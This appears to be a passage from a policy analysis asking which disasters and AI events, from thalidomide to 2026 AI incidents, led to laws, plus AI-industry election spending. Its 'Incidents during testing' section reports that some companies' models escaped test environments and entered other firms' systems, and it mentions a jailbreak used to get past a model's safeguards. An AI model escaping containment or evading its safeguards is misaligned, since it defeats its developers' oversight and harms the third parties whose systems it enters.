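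Equifax offered a year of free credit monitoring. Its chief executive resigned within three weeks and later testified to several congressional committees. The financial industry continued to win votes in Congress. On 24 October, after lobbying by banks, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a federal rule that would have made it easier for customers to join class actions against financial companies. Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed heavy penalties for breaches, but Republicans controlled both houses.

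In May 2018 Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, in a law that mainly relaxed banking rules. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states. No general federal privacy law followed. California did pass a broad privacy law in June 2018, but largely because campaigners had collected enough signatures to put a stricter version to voters.

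### Five conditions to check

The four cases suggest five conditions that make a law more likely. Each is useful only if somebody can check it before knowing whether a law will pass.

An event has identifiable victims if, within about a month, news reports name people whose injuries or losses experts attribute to it. It has a clear cause if investigators identify a specific failure that a rule could address. A proposal is ready if its text was written before the event and had majority support in at least a committee. An official owns the proposal if she has publicly committed to it and can bring it to a vote. Support is organised if groups with paid staff are still lobbying for the proposal six months after the event.

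| Condition | Thalidomide | Exxon Valdez | Three Mile Island | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes, mostly abroad | Yes, including fishing communities | No confirmed deaths | Millions exposed, but few could trace a loss to the breach |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Several, including equipment and operators | Yes |
| Ready proposal | Yes, though a committee had weakened it | Yes, after more than a decade of bills | No | Several rival bills |
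| Official who owned it | Kefauver, a subcommittee chairman | Mitchell, the majority leader | None with a reform that could pass | Sponsors from the minority party |
| Organised support after six months | Not needed, because the law passed in 12 weeks | Yes, including environmental groups | Yes, but for stopping construction | Limited, against stronger industry groups |
| Major statute | Yes | Yes | No | No |

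The two successes differed from the two failures most clearly in having a ready proposal and an official with the power to advance it. Knowing what caused the event was not enough, since investigators soon knew how the hackers had entered Equifax's systems. Organised support was not enough either. The anti-nuclear movement was large and active, but most legislators opposed what it was asking for.

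The event still mattered. In June 1962, Kefauver had a finished bill and a subcommittee, but he was losing. By August, his proposal had changed little, but more people were paying attention to it. The long delay over oil liability also suggests that events matter.

### Choosing cases after a law has passed

The main objection to this research is that people usually notice a focusing event because a law followed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 serious accidents and passes a law after ten of them. A bill was ready in nine of those ten cases, and in 81 of the other 90. The country therefore legislated after 10% of accidents whether or not a bill was ready, so having one made no difference. Someone who studied only the ten laws would see that nine had a ready bill and could wrongly conclude that ready bills matter.

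Kingdon's framework is especially prone to the problem because a researcher can decide after a bill passes that a window must have been open. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report that critics have faulted studies using the framework for not defining and measuring its main concepts consistently. The difficulty is not a shortage of cases, as Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that found 311 applications between 2000 and 2014. DeLeo and colleagues describe efforts to agree on shared hypotheses and test them systematically.

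Another remedy is to start with events instead of laws. Birkland compared whole classes of disaster, including ones that changed little, to see how attention in Congress varied with the type of event and the groups involved. Baumgartner and Jones tracked decades of hearings and news coverage, including the long periods when nothing happened. Peters and Hogwood counted agency changes, a measure that did not depend on anyone's view of which crises had been important. These methods are better at explaining attention and government activity than at showing that an event caused a particular law.

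The objection also applies to the four cases above. Their outcomes are well known, and the five conditions come from comparing them, so finding that the conditions fit these cases doesn't test them. Four cases are also too few to show how much each condition contributes. A fair test would select new events by a fixed rule, such as the amount of damage or news coverage, apply the conditions to them, and then check whether officials acted within a set period.

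A study of whether disasters cause laws to pass would have to count laws that passed without one, such as the 1978 law that deregulated the airlines. If such laws are common, some of the laws that follow disasters would probably have passed anyway.

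## Which AI events led to official action, 2023 to 2026

The thalidomide and *Exxon Valdez* disasters each led Congress to pass a major law regulating the industry responsible. By December 2026, no AI event had led Congress to do the same for frontier developers, although several had prompted officials to act in other ways. These responses differ in legal force, though news reports often lump them together. A statement, such as a speech, a letter to a company or a hearing, binds nobody, and neither does a bill until it becomes law. An executive act, such as a presidential order or a licence requirement, can take effect within hours, but the president can withdraw it just as fast. A law stays in force until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down.

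### Three early warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Three days after the *New York Times* published his warning, the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report their safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

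The order came within six months of Hinton's resignation, but officials had plenty of other reasons to act. ChatGPT had launched the previous November, and in March thousands of people, including many AI researchers, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Executive acts are also easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

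Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety measures and employment practices, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. The senators cited recent reports about the company, and Leike was only one of several former employees who had complained that spring. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Scott Wiener had introduced it in February, three months before Leike resigned.

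Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg, who compared the reach of these warnings for *Fortune*, names no official who acted on the letter. It was also less specific than the others because Sharma blamed a series of interconnected crises as well as AI.

### Early government access to new models

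On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Mythos had not harmed anyone, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. But it gave officials a specific danger to worry about, a cyberattack on banks, hospitals or power companies.

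White House aides drafted an order under which the government could examine such models before their release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that his adviser David Sacks hated the order too (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Some reports credited Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with changing the president's mind. Musk and Meta both said the conversations with Trump took place only after he had decided, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

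Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the reversal to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They feared that criminals or foreign governments would use Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to attack critical infrastructure. Executives at several large AI companies also told the White House that it could not postpone an order forever. Aides cut the review period from 90 days to 30 but made few other substantive changes.

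Mythos is therefore the best explanation for the order, which followed its announcement by eight weeks. The order requires little of developers. Under The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing. The administration reportedly completed the details in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

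### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after signing the order, the administration went much further. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

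Those involved disagree about what prompted the letter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces it to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

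The government has given other reasons. Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

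According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic.

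The timing suggests that Amazon's report triggered the decision. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. Within a day of Jassy's call, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The NSA's earlier worries help explain why a single report had so much effect. Kessler's denial could be accurate if officials had already begun their own evaluation, though he did not describe one in detail. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials less patient, but it was not their only concern. DW reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

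People also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Sacks said that Amodei had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026).

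The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after less than three weeks. Their legal basis had been doubtful, because customers use these models over the internet and export law doesn't normally cover remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply the controls to AI models and access to them. But the episode gave companies more reason to follow the voluntary order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

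### Incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had left test environments, and that those from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other companies' systems. Nobody was physically hurt. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code.

Members of the House proposed the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The kill switch bill, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was acting dangerously and against its developer's intentions. The incident made the FRONTIER Act more newsworthy but did not inspire it, since its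 sponsors had published a draft in June. The same is true of Senator Mark Warner's proposal for compulsory NSA testing of the most powerful models, which he made shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

On 28 July, employees of AI companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and 1,324 had signed a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argued that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Their request was unusual for an industry, but it was too general for a legislator to vote on because it asked for tools that did not exist yet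 and did not endorse a bill.

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitored its models during tests, and 22 sent questions to Anthropic (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat who had led the effort, called the reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. As the minority party, the Democrats could not subpoena the company. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee separately published a request for a briefing from OpenAI, and a Republican, Andy Ogles, had also signed it.

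Trump had already made a federal law less likely. On 7 August he said members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

### Why Jacob Coxon's warning spread

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Hajdari's *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies in posts on X of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

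Coxon's posts had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview with Coxon the next day, puts the total above 115 million. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's posts and roughly 1 million for the first 48 hours of Sharma's. *Fortune* acknowledges that its journalists used generative AI to research Lichtenberg's article, so these two older figures are less certain than Coxon's, which Axios supports. But even if Leike's posts had five times as many views as Lichtenberg reports, Coxon's would still have had almost four times as many. Hinton issued his warning through a newspaper, so it has no comparable figure.

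Seniority cannot explain the difference. Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in the field, while Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic. His short tenure may even have made him more persuasive, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He could say he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the technology's power, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

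Colleagues still at Anthropic also supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though he stressed that current models posed relatively little risk. Two other safety researchers there also backed Coxon's account. Their support made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. It may better explain why the story lasted than why it started.

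Recent news also helped. Readers had heard all summer about models escaping their tests, and Pachocki had called for a slowdown days earlier. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known in mathematics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* also points to the backlash against data centres and the upcoming elections.

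Lichtenberg considers data centres the most important factor, arguing that Coxon was speaking to people who were already angry about AI. That would help explain why Leike had a smaller audience in 2024, when few people had heard of the issue. It is a weaker explanation for Sharma's case, since he resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning. By September, the incidents, the elections and Coxon's more specific claim were also possible explanations, and comparing two resignations cannot separate their effects. Luck may also have mattered, since a post that gains attention early is more likely to gain more.

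### What officials did next

Congress responded more broadly than it had to earlier warnings by AI company employees, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the first three days. But most of the bills they promoted predated Coxon's resignation.

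Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on a television talk show that he found the posts "highly concerning" and was working on a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". In mid-September the negotiators were considering requiring developers to take reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send in government auditors. The bill would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

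Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligent AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he and Greg Casar had announced that plan on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Lori Trahan said it was "past time" for Congress to act, but she had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Lieu joked that Coxon's posts were "exhibit number 739" for his kill switch bill. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on AI agents the day after the resignation, but cited the Hugging Face incident as their reason.

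On 9 September, Governor Newsom of California signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The timing was a misleading coincidence. The legislature had finished its session at the end of August, so Coxon could not have influenced any votes on the bill.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI the same week and sent it 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was responding to the company's own report on the Hugging Face incident, but his letter also mentioned the Anthropic researchers. He attributed the estimate of more than 10% to three of them, although press reports quote only Hubinger giving that number. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. One witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate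 AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

The attention did increase support for some proposals. Several Democrats wanted a select committee on AI, which would concentrate expertise that is now spread across many committees. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong but supported the committee anyway, because it would save other members' staff from studying the subject. By November, however, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority, Lau and colleagues report. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes more plans that Democrats put forward on 7 October, including a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers.

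Coxon's clearest influence was on a city government. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify in October alongside officials from the AI companies. The council was considering bills to reward whistleblowers, let injured people sue developers, and require outside checks of some systems (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*). Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* also reports a proposal for a city-run kill switch. None of these had become law, and it is unclear how a city could shut down a model that runs in another state.

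The House had only four working days left before the elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation could not be rushed. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over technology companies.

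### Deaths of young chatbot users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

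State legislators moved faster than the courts. New York passed a law on companion chatbots in its budget in May 2025, and the law took effect that November. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. The state Senate had already passed the bill when Raine's parents sued. The legislature gave it final approval a few weeks later, and Newsom signed it in October, about a year after the first lawsuit.

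SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Unlike the state laws on frontier models, SB 243 also lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them.

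These child-safety laws impose costs on some of the same companies as the frontier laws, but parents were much more effective witnesses than experts on catastrophic risk. They could describe what had happened to a particular child and what a company might have done differently, and few legislators wanted to argue with them. Even Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws excluded child-safety laws from the preemption his advisers were to recommend to Congress.

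The parents also wanted a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but Newsom vetoed it the day he signed SB 243. He said it might in effect ban minors from using the technology altogether.

Congress has been slower than the states. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would give parents control over children's chatbot accounts and require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from assisting suicide. The vote was unanimous, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Supporters ranged from the American Federation of Teachers to conservative groups close to Trump, but the bill has not become law. A broader bill on children's online safety passed the Senate 91 to 3 in the previous Congress but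 did not become law either. By 2026 it was back before the same committee, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

Young victims won one federal law, the Take It Down Act. Several teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them campaigned for it with their parents, and Melania Trump also campaigned for it. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. It places hardly any duties on the companies that train AI models, so frontier developers had little reason to fight it.

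### Local opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres grew without a single dramatic event. Residents worried about noise, water and higher electricity bills as companies proposed more and larger sites. Lichtenberg reports that national opposition first reached a majority in February and March 2026, according to three separate trackers, including Gallup. This pattern is closer to the slow build-up that Baumgartner and Jones described than to Birkland's focusing events.

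Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Lichtenberg. The total is hard to interpret because a delay may last only a few months. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. If the proportions were similar in 2026, opponents blocked less than a third of the $130 billion.

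Local campaigns have also produced binding rules. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already placed a moratorium on new data centres in the state, Dugan reports. In the US Senate, a bill with new protections for electricity customers won a preliminary vote by 73 to 25 on 9 November. The bill would also change the rules on federal permits, so some senators may have voted for it because they wanted more construction.

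Olson's theory helps explain why these campaigns succeed more often than national ones, since the neighbours of a proposed site are a small group with much to lose. Local governments usually control land use, so residents can speak at meetings to officials who depend on their votes. Like the moratorium's opponents, the residents only have to agree on what they don't want. A company can respond by moving to another town, so a local victory may do little to slow AI development. Such a victory also doesn't require anyone to make a model safer.

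### What separates law from talk

The table compares the events. Its last column gives the strongest official response that followed each event, whether or not the event caused it.

| Event | Who was harmed | How far the news spread | What was ready beforehand | Strongest response, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton resigns, May 2023 | Nobody yet | International press | No detailed bill | Executive order within six months, revoked in 2025 |
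| Leike resigns, May 2024 | Nobody yet | 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg | SB 1047 in California | Senators' letter after two months |
| Sharma resigns, February 2026 | Nobody yet | About 1 million views in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg | State frontier bills | None known |
| Anthropic reveals Mythos, April 2026 | Nobody | International press | No bill, but aides drafted an order | Executive order after eight weeks |
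| Amazon reports a jailbreak, June 2026 | Nobody | At first, only a few officials | Existing export powers | Licence requirement after one day, lifted within three weeks |
| OpenAI discloses a test incident, July 2026 | Several companies | National press | Draft of the FRONTIER Act | Two bills after two days |
| Coxon resigns, September 2026 | Nobody yet | Over 115 million views in about a day | Several federal bills | Hearings within a month |
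| Chatbot deaths, 2024–2025 | Named teenagers | National press | SB 243, by the time of the second lawsuit | State law about a year after the first lawsuit |
| Data-centre expansion | Neighbours, and possibly electricity customers | Local press, then national | Land-use powers and ballot measures | Over 40 ballot measures, after several years of local disputes |

Publicity is a poor predictor of official action. Coxon reached more people than anyone else in the table, but the response was mostly statements, while Amazon's private report led to a binding order within a day. A ready proposal may be necessary, but by 2024 some legislator nearly always had one, so it cannot explain why the test incidents led only to bills while the chatbot deaths led to laws.

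Identifiable victims come closer to explaining the difference. Officials could meet people harmed by chatbots and fake nude images, and both issues led to laws now in force. No frontier bill in Congress involved such victims. But California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws without them, which suggests that victims matter less when a rule is narrow enough for large developers to accept.

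The best single predictor of official action is whether the people who must approve a measure are willing to do so, which researchers can often check before the outcome is known. Trump opposed new rules for frontier developers in August and again in September 2026, and no federal bill on such rules passed. He supported the Take It Down Act, which became law. Commerce officials did not need votes in Congress to restrict Anthropic's models, and where state law allowed local ballot measures, voters could pass one without anyone else's approval.

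Chatbot safety offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. California and Congress were responding to the same deaths, the same parents and much of the same evidence, yet California had a law within a year of the first lawsuit and Congress still had only bills. The difference was in the institutions. Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office in California, while a bill in Congress usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, time on a crowded calendar and the president's signature. The comparison is imperfect because state legislators may also find it easier to vote for a rule whose costs fall partly on companies and customers elsewhere.

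None of this proves that an event caused the response that followed it. Members of the current Congress have introduced about one AI bill a week since January 2025, by POGO's count. A researcher could therefore expect to find a new AI bill and a recent warning in the news in the two weeks after almost any date. As with lobbying, drafts and dated records would be better evidence. The strongest cases so far are the June 2026 order and the export controls, where officials explained their reasons to reporters within days.

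It is also too early to conclude that the summer's incidents will not lead to legislation. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act almost 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and the same interval after OpenAI's disclosure will end in December 2027. If Congress has passed a law on frontier developers by then, the law's supporters will probably credit the incidents, although its sponsors may well have written much of the text before the incidents became public.

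## Election spending in 2026 and the split within the industry

Many of the legislators who will decide whether the summer's incidents lead to a law won their seats in November 2026. AI companies' executives, employees and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on those elections, some backing a network of super PACs that opposed strict AI regulation and others backing one that supported it.

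### The method the industry copied

Leading the Future, the network against strict rules, copied the methods of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent it against candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the California Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, all of whom lost (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*).

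A committee like this can discourage critics without defeating all of them. If a few politicians lose their seats after criticising the industry, others may decide the subject isn't worth the risk.

The advertisements seldom need to mention the industry, because they work better when they address subjects voters already care about. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, but other politicians could find out from public filings who had paid for it.

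The method depends on voters not caring much about the industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sponsoring a strict bill wins a legislator 0.1 percentage points of the vote, because few people notice it. There is a one-in-ten chance that the committee will attack her for it, which would reduce her vote by 4 points. Her expected loss from an attack is 0.4 points, more than she gains, so she has a reason to stay quiet. If voters care about the issue, sponsoring the bill might win her a full point. An attack might also reduce her vote by only 2 points, since she can tell voters who is paying for it. Her expected loss is then 0.2 points, so she does better by sponsoring the bill.

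Piper argued in June 2026 that the method was failing because Americans were starting to care intensely about AI, whereas few voters follow cryptocurrency. That overstates how highly voters ranked AI, since hardly any named it as their main issue that summer. But a low-ranked issue can still hurt a candidate if her opponent can make voters dislike the source of her money.

### Two networks and their donors

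The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It supports Democrats through its Think Big committee and Republicans through American Mission. In October 2026 it added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

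Public First started a few months later to oppose it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its two main committees as Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. Its non-profit, Public First Action, opposes any federal freeze on state laws unless it comes with adequate federal safeguards. The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both accept some safeguards, including protections for children, and differ most over preemption.

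Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, half of the $80 million reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that the company barred the group from spending that money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

Under the restriction, Anthropic's corporate money could not pay for advertisements supporting a candidate. It could still help the network's campaigns indirectly, because a non-profit that uses one donor's gift for research and public education can spend more of its other donations on elections. Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered.

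### What the networks spent

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $27.9 million to $140 million, mostly because they measure different things. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes that sum as committed money, so it may include unpaid pledges.

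Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show much less. Citation Needed puts the committees' combined receipts at $80.8 million. But NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million, which the total seems to count twice. Outside donors therefore gave about $75.8 million.

The best figure for the network's campaign spending is $37.3 million. Citation Needed takes it from reports of independent expenditures, which committees must file when they pay for messages for or against a federal candidate. Two other counts add up to about the same total. The network spent $27.38 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million in the general election, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

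NDTV Profit reports a higher figure of at least $54 million. That probably covers all the network's spending, including staff, grants to its non-profit and a campaign for governor of Florida. Stan reports that the network had just over $20 million left, and subtracting this from $75.8 million gives about $55 million.

Gage's figure of $27.9 million, from a tracker run by the publication *Transformer*, is almost certainly incomplete, because Hashim and Irwin (2026) had counted $28.4 million three weeks earlier in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

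| Network | Amount | What it probably measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money raised or pledged, including for affiliates | Axios |
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | Donations to its super PACs | Citation Needed, less the transfer |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | All spending | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Messages about federal candidates | Citation Needed |
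| Public First | $63 million | The group's own total for the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| All committees favouring stricter rules | $44.4 million | Messages about federal candidates, to 6 November | Gage |

Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to check. Either donors other than Anthropic supplied all of it, or some came from Anthropic's restricted gifts and the figure includes issue campaigns that do not count as election spending. According to FEC data, committees favouring stricter rules spent more on federal candidates than Leading the Future did, though reports due on 3 December may change the totals.

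We would not expect this from Olson's account, but Marwell and Oliver's point about committed donors helps explain it, because a small number of people paid for much of the campaign. Gage lists Anthropic researchers, other AI employees, teachers' unions and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen among the donors.

### The New York primary

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so strongly Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on 23 June 2026 was very likely to take the seat. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, entered the race in October 2025.

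Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. According to Citation Needed, he was the only federal candidate it spent money to oppose, so it used the punishing part of Fairshake's method on just one person. Unlike Fairshake, it also talked about its own industry. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* describes an early advertisement in which the group argued that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The spending on both sides seemed mainly to make Bores better known in a crowded field.

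Groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stan attributes about $15 million of this to Public First, though Sledge's total for the two networks implies about $13 million. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent nearly $2 million.

Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. Lasher told supporters that neither of the "two big AI companies" would influence his decisions and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

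Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The pro-Bores groups outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the attacks may have been very effective, or both campaigns may have had little effect. Polls taken before and after each wave of advertising would help, but they could not separate the effect of the advertisements from that of everything else in the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who took Leading the Future's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Leading the Future could also have kept quiet because the winner shared Bores's views.

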